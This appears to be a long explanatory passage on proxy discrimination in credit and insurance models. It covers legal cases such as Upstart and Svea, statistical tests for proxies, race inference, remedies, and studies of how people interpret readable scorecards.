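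Questions from US senators then revealed how the input worked. Relman Colfax reports that Upstart sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight groups, mainly by their incoming students' average admission-test scores, and that the model used the group an applicant's college was in. More than 95 percent of historically black colleges were in the bottom half. Comparing loan quotes could have suggested that applicants from Howard were charged more than those from New York University, but not that test scores were the reason.

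Upstart stopped using the test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80 percent of students belong to the same racial group. Suppose graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. The model would then treat one of these colleges whose graduates earn $44,000 like another college whose graduates earn $55,000, because both figures are 10 percent above the average for their type of college. The 80 percent threshold leaves many colleges out. The federal definition of a Hispanic-serving institution, for example, requires only 25 percent Hispanic enrollment.

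In December 2020 Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed Relman Colfax to examine the model. Under the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), the firm was to look for adverse effects on protected groups and for less discriminatory models that predicted equally well.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four reports, did not support the proxy allegation. It found no quantitative evidence that any input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. A close proxy is an input whose predictive power comes solely or largely from its link to the protected attribute. Some inputs did predict whether a borrower was 62 or over, but the firm found no sign that this was the main reason they were useful. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021), which had helped to bring the complaint,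 had already called the result on race and national origin a "key finding".

The monitors tested the model after Upstart had dropped the admission-test scores, so they did not clear the version that started the dispute. They also tested inputs one at a time, and they acknowledge that several inputs can together act as a proxy in such a model even if none does so alone.

Relman Colfax found that Upstart's model approved black applicants less often than white applicants, by a margin large enough to trigger a search for alternatives. The firm measured the gap without adjusting for creditworthiness and said that the gap did not by itself prove a violation. Upstart told National Mortgage News (*Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*) that such gaps are an industry-wide problem and reflect decades of racial inequity, including in credit scores.

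Upstart could also point to figures that the CFPB published in 2019. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model that the company had built for comparison, and the increase was between 23 and 29 percent in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. The CFPB did not check these figures, and even if they are right, a similar percentage increase for every group need not reduce a disparity. If a traditional model approves 60 percent of white and 40 percent of black applicants, and both rates rise by a quarter, the new rates are 75 and 50 percent. The adverse impact ratio is still 0.67, and the gap has grown from 20 to 25 percentage points.

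### A failed claim about country of birth

A proxy claim also failed before the European Court of Justice (2017), in a case that involved no scoring model. A car-finance lender asked for an extra identity document, a passport or residence permit, from applicants whose driving licence showed that they were born outside the European Union and the neighbouring free-trade countries. The rule was easy to see because the affected customers received the request.

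The court held that this was neither direct nor indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, because country of birth alone isn't enough to presume that someone belongs to a particular ethnic group. Defining proxies by correlation would probably have led to the opposite result, since people born outside Europe are much more likely than other applicants to belong to an ethnic minority.

### "It predicts repayment"

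Lenders usually defend a disputed input by saying that it predicts who will repay, which they have to judge somehow. Svea cited economic reasons for its methods. Its country manager also argued that a lender must be free to decide whom it lends to, and that the whole industry used similar scoring.

This defence fails for a protected attribute even if the prediction is accurate. Langenbucher (2022) explains in *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI* that a lender may not use someone's sex to estimate their risk of default, however useful a signal it may be. A lender may still try to justify using a neutral input that correlates with sex, such as part-time work, under disparate impact or its European counterpart, indirect discrimination.

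The Finnish tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, but held that lenders must do this by assessing the applicant's own credit behaviour, income and assets, and may not decide solely on statistics about other people. Cuomo's complaint about college defaults was similar.

Taken literally, this would rule out every scorecard. A late payment lowers an applicant's score because *other people* with late payments went on to default. The Finnish supervisor, FIN-FSA, has a more workable rule. It lets banks use statistical methods to supplement verified information about the customer's finances, provided the result doesn't discriminate. Inputs also differ in how they relate to the applicant. A late payment is something the applicant did, and income is what they will repay from, whereas a former classmate's default is neither. College is harder to classify, because where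 people study can affect what they earn as well as reflect their race or family background.

Earnest's case raises the more basic question of whether the input predicted anything. The attorney general alleged that the company had no firm procedure for determining whether the inputs its staff chose would predict default. The points in a scorecard can look calculated even if someone chose them because they seemed reasonable.

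At Upstart, the monitors assumed that the model met a legitimate need, but they and the company disagreed about how much accuracy a lender may insist on. The monitors found an alternative model that would have approved black applicants at a rate closer to that of white applicants. It scored slightly worse on Upstart's measure of accuracy, which combines predictions of default and early repayment. The monitors considered this acceptable because the score was within the range that Upstart's own model might plausibly produce. Upstart wanted to compare the two models directly.

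Suppose Upstart's model scores 100, give or take 2, and the alternative scores 99. The alternative passes under the monitors' rule because 99 lies between 98 and 102. But if both models are tested on the same loans, much of the chance variation affects them equally, so the difference between their scores might be 1, give or take 0.3. The alternative is then measurably worse under Upstart's rule, and the company may reject it.

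Upstart is right that its method is better at detecting a small difference. The monitors replied that a detectable difference can still be too small to matter to the business, which seems the stronger argument in a legal dispute. They found the two models essentially indistinguishable when judged only on predicting default, although their estimates of the wider business effects were mixed. They warned that lenders will rarely adopt an alternative if it must match the original exactly. Upstart still disagreed, and the monitors conceded that a court might agree with Upstart. By then Upstart had updated its model, so the monitors never recommended that it adopt this alternative.

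### Who could see the input, and who looked

Some of these inputs were in plain view for years, and nobody stopped their use. The ZIP code had its own row in the retailer's table. Earnest's staff selected the cohort default rate by hand, eight years after Cuomo had publicly compared it to redlining and a year after the Sallie Mae order. According to the attorney general, nobody at Earnest calculated the rate's effect on different groups. The settlement came almost eight years after the company had removed the rate from its model.

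In other cases, being able to see an input made the finding possible. Once the Finnish authorities had Svea's points, they could change one entry and recalculate the score, so the tribunal could say that the applicant would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The calculation needed no data on anyone else, and it needed no judgement about proxies because sex and language were themselves scored. Massachusetts could likewise identify the subscore it objected to, give the exact date of its removal and ban its return. But to allege that the subscore harmed black and Hispanic applicants more often, the attorney general needed to know how it differed between groups, and no scorecard contains that information.

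The Upstart dispute falls between these two patterns. The application form visibly asked about college, so campaigners knew what to test. But the weights were hidden, and they had to infer the effect of college from loan quotes while the model was changing. With a published scorecard, they could have quickly looked up the difference between Howard and New York University.

Upstart's unreadable model nevertheless received far more testing than Earnest's readable one. From 2017 the company reported results to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in return for a letter saying that the agency had no present plans to act against it. The agency renewed the arrangement in 2020 on condition that Upstart periodically test for adverse impact and research less discriminatory models. Three years of independent monitoring overlapped with the arrangement. The model probably drew this extra scrutiny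 more because it was unfamiliar than because of any harm it had been shown to do.

A handful of disputes can't establish how often readable scorecards help. If a lender notices a suspicious row in its own scorecard and quietly deletes it, there is no complaint or ruling, so public cases will tend to understate the benefit of readability. They are also weak evidence about complex models, whose proxies may never give anyone a reason to complain.

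The people with the most reason to object to an input often couldn't tell that it had been used. In a separate case against Svea, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman ordered the company to explain to a complainant how its automated decisions worked. At Earnest, employees who refused an application chose the official reasons from a drop-down menu, which at various times omitted some of the education inputs. An applicant who lost points because of their college's default rate could therefore receive a letter that gave a different reason.

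## Testing for proxies and removing them

Earnest's policy required a legal check of every new input, but nobody carried it out. A lender that wants to check for proxies can choose among several tests, which need different data and can give conflicting results for the same scorecard.

### Reading the list of inputs

The easiest test uses only the names of the inputs. A reviewer crosses out race, sex and age, and then anything that looks like a stand-in for them, such as a ZIP code. In 2019 the US housing department proposed making this a legal defence, so that a company accused of discrimination could answer that none of the factors in its algorithm was a substitute or close proxy for a protected attribute. The department left the provision out of its final rule a year later.

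In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the law professor Talia Gillis argues that such reviews fail even by their own standard. Gillis built a hypothetical lender from Boston mortgage application records, with simulated defaults, and first tried to recover attributes that the lender would have deleted. The remaining inputs predicted whether an applicant was older or younger than the local median with an AUC of 0.84, and marital status with an AUC of 0.90, so deleting the two columns had removed little of the information in them.

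Gillis then removed race and the ten inputs most correlated with it. The gap in median predicted risk between white and non-white borrowers narrowed but did not close. Part of the narrowing occurred because a model with fewer inputs distinguishes less sharply between borrowers, whatever their race.

A reviewer could instead allow only inputs with an obvious connection to repayment. Gillis objects that nobody knows the true causes of default well enough to write such a list, and that a list of traditional inputs would exclude people with no credit history, whose rent payments might show that they are reliable. In the simulation, a model limited to a few traditional inputs also predicted less accurately.

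Gillis writes about machine learning, and some of the argument is weaker for a scorecard with six inputs. A random forest can combine inputs in ways that a scorecard cannot, and six inputs contain less information about marital status than several dozen. But most of the Boston inputs were ordinary ones that lenders have used for decades, so a list of inputs that looks clean is poor evidence that a scorecard has no proxies. An input with a suspicious name is still a good reason to run one of the other tests, as Earnest's cohort default rate would have been.

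### Refitting with the protected attribute

The most direct test follows from the omitted-variable formula. The analyst fits the model twice to the same default records, once without the protected attribute and once with it, and compares the weights:

$$w_{\text{without}} - w_{\text{with}} = \gamma\delta$$

The difference is the proxy effect. In the earlier example, the weight on living in area X falls from 0.11 to 0.05 if both area and group membership affect default, but stays at 0.11 if only area does. The Federal Reserve applied this idea in its race-neutral scorecards.

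The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2007), a US consumer-protection agency, applied the test to credit-based insurance scores, which car insurers calculate from credit files to predict claims. Its data came from five companies with 27 percent of the US market. The insurers did not record race, so FTC staff added it from Social Security and census records and a list of Hispanic surnames.

The agency began by asking whether the scores predicted claims among people of the same race. If they had worked only by revealing race, they would have predicted nothing within a group. They predicted claims in every group. The agency then refitted its models with race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income included. The table gives the predicted claims of people in the lowest tenth of scores as a multiple of those in the highest tenth:

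| Type of cover | Without the added attributes | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries to other people | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision damage to the customer's car | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Theft and other damage to the customer's car | 1.95 | 1.74 |

The agency found no proxy effect for damage to other people's property. The last row of the table has the largest drop, but the agency warned that it lacked a good measure of how theft varies by location. Race may therefore have been standing in for location in that model.

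Using the scores raised the average predicted risk of African Americans by 10 percent and of Hispanic people by 4.2 percent. With weights from the refitted models, the increases were 8.9 and 3.5 percent. The proxy effect was about a ninth of the total increase for African Americans and a sixth for Hispanic people. For some ordinary inputs, the proxy effect was a larger share of the total. A variable for the riskiness of the customer's location raised Hispanic people's predicted risk by 3.3 percent without the added attributes and 2.2 percent with them, so a third of its effect came from acting as a proxy for those attributes.

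Consumer groups attacked the study, saying the insurance industry had handpicked the data, according to Insurance Journal's *Consumer, Civil Rights Groups* (2007). A lawyer quoted by the Consumer Federation of America (2007) accused the agency of playing down the racial impact it had found. The first complaint is about whether five companies can represent the market. The second is mostly about emphasis, since the same results show a small proxy effect and a large disparity.

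### When the test uses prices instead of defaults

In 2023 Colorado's insurance regulator drafted rules that would require life insurers to run a similar test. As Huang and Hooker describe the draft, the insurer fits one model with traditional underwriting factors and newer kinds of data, and a second that adds race. If the weight on a newer variable shifts between the two models, the regulator treats this as evidence that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination. The draft sets no minimum size for the shift. It also recommends logistic regression for approvals, a method in which weights can shift without any proxy effect.

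Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, found a statistical error in the usual way of judging such shifts. Analysts often treat the two weights as independent and add their variances. But both come from the same records, so most of the chance variation moves them together:

$$\text{Var}(w - w') = \text{Var}(w) + \text{Var}(w') - 2\,\text{Cov}(w, w')$$

Leaving out the last term makes the shift look far more uncertain than it is. Huang and Hooker showed this using the prices that 34 car insurers in Illinois quoted for one standard driver in 923 ZIP codes. They modelled price using the average cost of claims in each ZIP code, then added whether most residents belonged to minorities to the model. At one insurer, the weight on claims cost fell by 12.5 percent. The usual formula gave this shift a standard error of 0.0245, too large for the shift to be significant,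 while the corrected formula gave 0.0021.

None of the 34 insurers had a significant shift under the usual formula, but all of them did under the corrected one. For 16 of them, the weight changed by more than 10 percent, the threshold Huang and Hooker had chosen for a shift large enough to matter.

A deeper problem with running the test on prices is that it can miss proxy effects entirely. Suppose an auditor applies it to the predicted risks of the lender that uses only area X. These are 0.12, plus 0.11 for living in X, regardless of group. Area already explains the predicted risk perfectly, so adding group membership to the regression leaves the weight on area at 0.11, even in the mixed world, where more than half of it is proxy effect. The same would happen with any scorecard if the auditor had all of its inputs, binned as on the card, and used the score as the outcome. An insurer with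 a simple additive pricing formula could therefore pass Colorado's test on premiums, however large its proxy effects.

When an auditor does find a shift in prices, the cause may be that the audit is missing some of the company's inputs. In Illinois, the audit models explained on average only 44 percent of the variation in prices. Huang and Hooker acknowledge that approved factors they could not observe may explain part of the racial gap in prices, and these factors could also have contributed to the shifts. For credit, the test should use actual defaults, which only the lender or a credit bureau is likely to have.

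### Searching for combinations

Refitting produces one shift per row, and ten rows with small shifts can still add up to a strong stand-in for a group. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, devised a way to search for such combinations. Their method applies to models that add up weighted inputs, $\hat{Y} = \beta_1X_1 + \dots + \beta_nX_n$, as a scorecard does. They define a *component* as any part of that sum:

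$$P = \alpha_1\beta_1X_1 + \dots + \alpha_n\beta_nX_n, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1$$

An $\alpha$ of 1 includes all of a row's contribution, 0 leaves it out, and 0.5 includes half. Two numbers describe each component. With $Z$ for the protected attribute,

$$\text{Association} = \frac{\text{Cov}(P,Z)^2}{\text{Var}(P)\,\text{Var}(Z)}, \qquad \text{Influence} = \frac{\text{Var}(P)}{\text{Var}(\hat{Y})}$$

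Association is the squared correlation between the component and the attribute. Influence measures how much the component varies relative to the whole prediction. A component is a proxy if both reach thresholds the analyst sets.

The ten unrelated inputs from the earlier example each have a correlation of 0.24 with group membership, which gives each an association of 0.06. If the inputs have equal weights, their sum has an association of 0.38, because the group differences add up while the individual variation partly cancels out. With a threshold of 0.2, the search would find a proxy even though no single row is one.

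A component can also become a stronger proxy when one input cancels noise in another. Suppose the debt cardholders carry over from earlier months has an association of 0.4 with group membership, while their new purchases vary just as much but have no association with it. The card balance, the sum of the two, has an association of only 0.2. A model that subtracts purchases from the balance recovers the old debt and its association of 0.4. A reviewer who looked at purchases alone would have no reason to object to them.

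To find proxies, a computer searches for the values of $\alpha$ that give the most influence while keeping association above the threshold. The exact problem can be hard to solve, so Yeom and colleagues also give a quick approximation. It sometimes raises a false alarm, but if it finds no proxy, there is none. The simple model form makes this test easier. Their searches took less than a second, while an earlier version of the method, for classification models in general, needed too much computation to use on large real-world models.

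They tried the search on two policing examples. The first model used eight inputs and the records of 290,085 people to imitate a Chicago police model that predicts who will be involved in a shooting. Its proxies for race were weak. With an association threshold of 0.02, the most influential component had an influence of 0.23, and with a threshold of 0.05 it was below 0.01. The second model predicted violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs, with the difference between the black and white shares of the population as the protected attribute. The strongest association between any single input and this attribute was 0.73, but a component made from 58 inputs reached at least 0.85 and had an influence of 0.34. Another component varied 14.5 times as much as the prediction itself, because other inputs cancelled most of it.

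Those 90 inputs describe whole communities, and a community's racial make-up is easier to predict than one person's race, so the result probably overstates what a search would find in credit files. The Chicago model is closer in size to a scorecard.

Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05. But a lender could pass at 0.05 with a very large disparity for a small minority, because the association for a given gap between two groups depends on their relative sizes. If the groups' average scores are one standard deviation apart, the association is 0.25 when the groups are equally large and 0.0475 when one of them makes up 5 percent of applicants.

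Their definition is also broader than a proxy effect, because it applies regardless of why the component predicts default. Area X has an association of 0.36 and an influence of 1 in both worlds, so the search flags it in both. An analyst can exempt a legitimate input, such as income, but someone has to decide which inputs qualify. If income is exempt, the search ignores a proxy that stops being one when income is left out, unless the other inputs had made it a noticeably stronger proxy than income alone.

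### Comparing outcomes by group

Gillis argues that regulators should focus less on inputs and more on outcomes. The usual outcome test compares approval rates or prices across groups. Since 1978, US employment regulators have used a four-fifths guideline, which treats an adverse impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Outcome tests work equally well on a scorecard and a neural network, because the analyst doesn't look inside the model.

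Colorado's draft also includes an outcome test. The insurer estimates the differences between racial groups and passes if none is statistically significant, or if the significant ones are below 5 percentage points for approvals and 5 percent of the average premium for prices. Huang and Hooker object to letting a company pass just because a difference is not significant. Suppose one lender's approval gap is 3 points, give or take 1, and another's is 3 points, give or take 4. Both would pass Colorado's test, although the second lender's true gap could be 7 points. Huang and Hooker would pass only the first and tell the second to collect more data.

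They applied their stricter rule to the Illinois quotes, with a tolerance of $18.51 a year, and all 34 insurers failed the test. After adjusting for claims costs and for location in Chicago, they estimated that drivers in mostly minority ZIP codes would pay between $34 and $158 more. The insurance industry disputes whether the claims data measure each company's risks properly.

The result of an outcome test can depend heavily on such adjustments. The lender in the area example approves 20 percent of group 1 and 80 percent of group 0. If the analyst adjusts for area, this gap disappears, because everyone in the same area gets the same decision regardless of group. An analyst who accepts a proxy as a legitimate factor and adjusts for it will find no disparity from it.

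| Test on the lender that uses area X | Data needed | Mixed world | Area-only world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting with group membership | Inputs, groups, defaults | Weight falls from 0.11 to 0.05 | Weight stays at 0.11 |
| Search for components | Inputs, weights, groups | Association 0.36 | Association 0.36 |
| Approval rates by group | Decisions, groups | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.25 |
| Approval rates by group within each area | Decisions, groups, areas | No gap | No gap |

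Only refitting tells the two worlds apart, and it needs the most data.

### Guessing who belongs to which group

Every test except reading the list requires people's protected attributes, which US lenders generally may not ask for outside mortgage lending. Analysts therefore often infer race from names and addresses. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two figures for each racial group $k$: the share $a_k$ of people with the applicant's surname who belong to the group, and the share $b_k$ of the group's members who live in the applicant's area. The applicant's probability of belonging to a particular group $r$ is then

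$$\frac{a_r b_r}{\sum_k a_k b_k}$$

Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain surname are black and 60 percent are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The probability that a resident with this surname is black is 0.4 × 3 divided by (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67 percent. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which isn't quite true, because relatives often live near each other.

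Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version of the method that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They labelled each voter with the most probable group. Of the 433,825 black voters, 140,072 (almost a third) were labelled white. Of the voters labelled black, 74 percent had reported being black.

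Such errors mix the groups together. Suppose a lender approves 40 percent of black applicants and 80 percent of white applicants, and the labels are wrong at the North Carolina rates. Counting only these two groups, 23 percent of the applicants labelled black are white, and 11 percent of those labelled white are black. The approval rates then appear to be 49 and 76 percent, so the 40-point gap appears to be 27 points.

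The errors can also exaggerate a gap, because they aren't random. Xin and colleagues matched the voters with average car-insurance quotes for their ZIP code, age and sex. By self-reported race, black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Mixing alone would have reduced the estimate to $1.71, but the estimate using inferred race was $3.42. The method is more likely to label black voters correctly if they live in mostly black areas, and premiums tended to be higher there. This is an extreme case, since the quotes varied only with those three factors. A credit score depends less directly on where someone lives, so the exaggeration might be smaller.

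Label errors affect refitting more than the outcome tests. Suppose that in the mixed world the labels are wrong for a random 20 percent of each group. When the analyst adds them to the regression, the weight on area X falls from 0.11 to 0.094, whereas correct labels would bring it down to 0.05. The test finds 1.6 points of proxy effect and misses the other 4.4, because the area still contains information about group membership that the labels lack. The small shift could reassure a lender. Labels based partly on addresses would create another problem for an input like area X, because the analyst would be using place to test whether place is a proxy.

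The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau nonetheless relied on inferred race in a series of cases against car lenders that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether guesses about race could support penalties, but without them there would usually have been no test at all. Xin and colleagues cite work by Kallus and others showing that inferred labels usually determine only a range that must contain the disparity, not its exact size. An auditor could at least make this uncertainty clear by reporting the range.

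### Dropping an input

Deleting a row that a test has identified as a proxy can remove the legitimate part of its weight along with the disparity. If the lender in the mixed world drops area X, it has no inputs left and predicts a risk of 17.5 percent for everybody. The disparity disappears, but the lender can no longer distinguish people who default 23 percent of the time from people who default 12 percent of the time.

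When an input is deleted from a real scorecard, correlated inputs still provide much of the same information. When the Federal Reserve dropped inputs one at a time, most groups' average scores barely moved, and removing ten inputs did not eliminate Gillis's gap. FinRegLab, a research organisation, and the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess similarly found that changing a few inputs to credit models barely improved fairness.

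A scorecard's readability helps with oversight because an analyst who knows the shares of each group in each bin can divide the gap in average scores exactly among the rows. For a neural network, the division depends on which explanation method the analyst chooses. But deleting a scorecard row that accounts for 8 points of the gap may not close the gap by 8 points. To find out how much the gap would change, the lender has to refit the model and test it again, whatever its form.

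Deleting the protected attribute itself can widen a disparity. Gillis gives the example of colleges that discriminate against minority applicants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of each racial group are safer borrowers, who default 5 percent of the time, and half are riskier borrowers, who default 15 percent of the time. Among white borrowers, 80 percent of the safer half and 20 percent of the riskier half went to college. Among minority borrowers, 40 percent of the safer half and 10 percent of the riskier half did.

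Graduates default 7 percent of the time in both groups. Without a degree, white borrowers default 13 percent of the time and minority borrowers 11 percent, because more of the safer minority borrowers were kept out of college. If the groups are equally large, a model whose only input is whether a borrower has a degree predicts 11.8 percent for everyone without one. Its average prediction is 9.4 percent for white borrowers and 10.6 percent for minority borrowers, although both groups default 10 percent of the time. Adding race to the model would remove the gap between the average predictions.

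The same can happen with sex. If 4 percent of women and 8 percent of men with the same other inputs default, a model without sex predicts 6 percent for both when the groups are the same size. A lender that refuses anyone above 5 percent would then reject women it would otherwise have approved. Svea Ekonomi's points system in Finland scored women higher than men, and women lost that advantage when the tribunal banned the use of sex. Checking the sign of the weight on sex in a credit model helps show whether removing it would help women or hurt them.

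### Averaging the attribute out

In 2011, the economists Pope and Sydnor proposed a remedy that removes the proxy effect but keeps the input. The builder includes the protected attribute when fitting the model, so that the other weights no longer act as proxies for it. When scoring people, the lender replaces each person's attribute with the population average. In the mixed world, the refitted model starts from 0.10 and adds 0.05 for living in X and 0.10 for belonging to group 1.

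Half of the borrowers belong to group 1, so the lender adds half of that last 0.10 to everyone's prediction. Predicted risk falls from 0.23 to 0.20 in area X and rises from 0.12 to 0.15 elsewhere. Two people from the same area still get the same prediction whatever their group. The lender needs to know group membership only for the people whose records it uses to fit the model, not for applicants.

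The gap between the groups' average predicted risks falls from 6.6 to 3 percentage points. In the area-only world, the group's weight is zero and nothing changes, so the method affects only the part of a disparity that comes from a proxy effect. If the lender set prices by predicted risk, residents of X would pay less than before and people elsewhere would pay more.

Correcting the weight may not change any approvals. With a cut-off of 0.18, the lender still refuses everyone in X and approves everyone else, so the adverse impact ratio is still 0.25. On a scorecard with several rows, correcting one weight would reorder some applicants, but only a few if the proxy effect is small. The Federal Reserve's version of this method barely changed the average scores of racial groups, and it would have widened the gap between age groups.

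The lender also gives up some accuracy. The corrected model predicts a default rate of 20 percent for people in X, when the actual rate is 23 percent, because it does not use the information about group membership that their address contains.

This remedy is a little easier with a scorecard. The builder refits the weights and prints a new table, which anyone can compare with the old one row by row. With a complex model, the lender can calculate each applicant's prediction once for every group and average the results, but has no table that shows what changed. The remedy's legality is uncertain for both kinds of model. Gillis questions whether a lender may include a protected attribute to reduce disparities, though some scholars think the law leaves more room for this than people usually assume.

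### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can build many models instead of correcting one, measure the accuracy and adverse impact ratio of each, and look for one that has a better ratio without losing much accuracy. Such a model is called a *less discriminatory alternative*. Under the traditional disparate impact test, its existence could decide a case.

In a 2003 law, Congress told the FTC to look for a credit-based insurance score that predicted claims as well as existing approaches but had smaller differences between racial and ethnic groups. The agency first built the most predictive score it could from 180 credit-history variables. It then tried several techniques to find another score that predicted claims as well with smaller group differences, and found none. It concluded that no such model was readily available, but noted that one might still exist.

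Later searches have been more successful. Langlade and colleagues' points tables for Taiwan differed widely in how they treated women, and the alternative that the monitors found at Upstart narrowed a racial gap. Both searches allowed a small loss of accuracy, while the FTC was looking for a model that predicted just as well, so these results don't contradict the FTC's. How often a search succeeds will depend on how much accuracy the searcher will give up.

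A readable form does little to help the search itself, because a computer compares the candidates by their results, but it does help a reviewer make the final choice. A search that rewards smaller disparities may select an input because it identifies members of the disadvantaged group, so that the model can give them extra points. A reviewer could notice this on a scorecard if a new row awarded points for, say, an account at a bank whose customers are mostly black, but could easily miss it in a model with a thousand inputs. Such an adjustment could also create a legal problem, because the 2026 federal commentary applies to deliberate proxies that favour a protected group too.

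## How well people predict and check readable models

A reviewer will catch a row that stands in for race only if they read the table correctly and know enough about the people it scores. Reading a scorecard takes three skills. *Computing a score* means adding up one applicant's points, such as the 582 in the first example. *Predicting a change* means working out how the score or decision would change if the applicant's circumstances changed, for instance after a raise. *Foreseeing effects across a population* means knowing how approval rates will differ between groups, which also requires the group shares that aren't on the card.

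### Predicting the output

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a linear regression, which adds up weighted inputs as a scorecard does. In the first three experiments, some participants were given a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others were given one with eight. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from what people saw.

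After ten practice apartments, participants in the first two experiments guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Those who saw two weights came closest, while those who saw eight did worst, even worse than those who saw none. Eight inputs is not many for a scorecard, since the Federal Reserve's had nine or ten. Participants who saw the weights could have calculated the prediction by multiplying and adding, but everyone earned a flat $2.50 regardless of accuracy. The result is therefore better evidence of how people judge a table at a glance than of whether they can compute a score.

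Seeing how a simple model worked did not make people rely on it more. In the first experiment, people who saw the model's two weights reported slightly more confidence in it than people given the hidden eight-input version had in theirs, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But their own price estimates were no closer to the model's predictions, and the difference in confidence disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices. On ordinary apartments, people's estimates would on average have been more accurate if they had copied the model's prediction instead of adjusting it.

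The researchers also included apartments that the model badly overpriced. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see this weight corrected the error less than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms largely removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. If so, a lender could reduce the problem by having staff look at the applicant's file before the scorecard.

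However, the researchers had found this weakness by reading the model's weights. They saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the test apartments accordingly, which they say would have been harder with a hidden model. They were looking for faults in the model, while the participants were judging one apartment at a time. A bank's model validator, who checks models independently of the people who built them, is in much the same position as the researchers.

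### Predicting a change

People find it harder to work out what would reverse a decision than to predict the decision. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six measurements. Participants learned from an approximation of the network, which was a table of weights, a small decision tree, or a mixture of both. On wines, people who had studied the weights predicted the answer correctly 72.3 percent of the time with the weights hidden (guessing would give 50 percent). When participants had to reverse the answer by changing one measurement, people with weights succeeded 43.6 percent of the time and people with trees 26.8 percent.

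These figures probably understate how well people would do with a scorecard. The weights and trees matched the network's answers in only 90 percent of cases, and participants were asked for the smallest change that would alter the answer. Someone could read the weights correctly, choose a change just large enough according to them, and still not alter the network's answer. A scorecard has no such mismatch, because the table is the model. On the other hand, the researchers had already excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension check. They also let participants change only one measurement, whereas a pay raise changes two rows of the six-row card at once.

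Rules were sometimes easier to use than weights. On the mushroom data, people shown a decision tree predicted 78.7 percent of answers correctly, compared with 65.6 percent for people shown weights. The researchers think this was partly because a simple sum fit that data less well.

People seem to find it much easier to predict the direction of a change in a model's output than whether the change will be large enough to reverse a decision. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) showed 36 people, mostly finance or risk professionals and AI researchers, several short models for loan default and online fraud. Between 92 and 100 percent of answers correctly identified how a stated condition affected the prediction. An applicant who wants to know whether paying off a card would bring approval also needs to know whether the effect would be large enough.

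### When a readable model grows too long

Lumadjeng and colleagues started with an equation that predicts loan default by multiplying 42 inputs, each raised to its own power. Its form is transparent because every number in it is visible, but few people could follow it. The researchers cut it to seven inputs with almost no loss of accuracy. Respondents found three simpler versions of the shortened equation even easier: a rule that gives only the direction of each effect, a scorecard, and a count of the warning signs that apply.

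The shorter versions make some problems obvious. The seven inputs include the total interest received and the size of the last payment, which exist only after a loan has begun, so a lender could use this model to monitor existing loans but not to judge new applicants. A reader could easily miss these two among 42 inputs.

But simplifying a model can also change how it treats people. The shortened fraud equation includes the customer's sex, raised to a power of only 0.01. Switching from one sex to the other changes the equation's output by about 7 percent, while moving from the lowest to the highest value of the most important input changes it about 48-fold. The scorecard gives every input at least one point, so sex counts for 1 point out of 9. The card flags a customer at 8 points, and for some customers that one point decides whether they are flagged. The tally flags a customer only when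 all four of its conditions hold, and one of them is being of a particular sex, so it can never flag anyone of the other sex. A reader who understood the tally correctly would therefore be badly wrong about how much sex matters in the equation it came from.

The scorecard was also much less accurate for loans. On a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.10, the seven-input equation scored 0.885 and the scorecard 0.329. This result does not fairly represent scorecards in general, because the researchers deliberately split each input only once, at its median. Someone building a scorecard would normally use several bins and refit the weights.

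### Noticing unfair treatment

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing whether a reader can spot a proxy. The researchers added invented genders and universities to records of small loans, then trained logistic regressions on them. One model used gender openly. Another instead used the applicant's university, a proxy for gender because some were women's colleges. Each of 350 lay participants saw ten applicants, and the model predicted that 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women would repay on time. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input raised or lowered the prediction.

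The chart made people more likely to call the model unfair when it used gender, but had no significant effect on their opinion when it used university. Some people came to rate the colleges as the model did, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". With either model, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than people who didn't.

The researchers then told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths guideline, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. People with the university model who received both facts became more likely to call it unfair. Those who also had the chart approved more women than before, but their decisions were no fairer overall than those of people given neither the chart nor the facts. Participants had lacked the link between university and gender, the $\delta$ of the omitted-variable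 formula, which a chart of the model's weights could not show.

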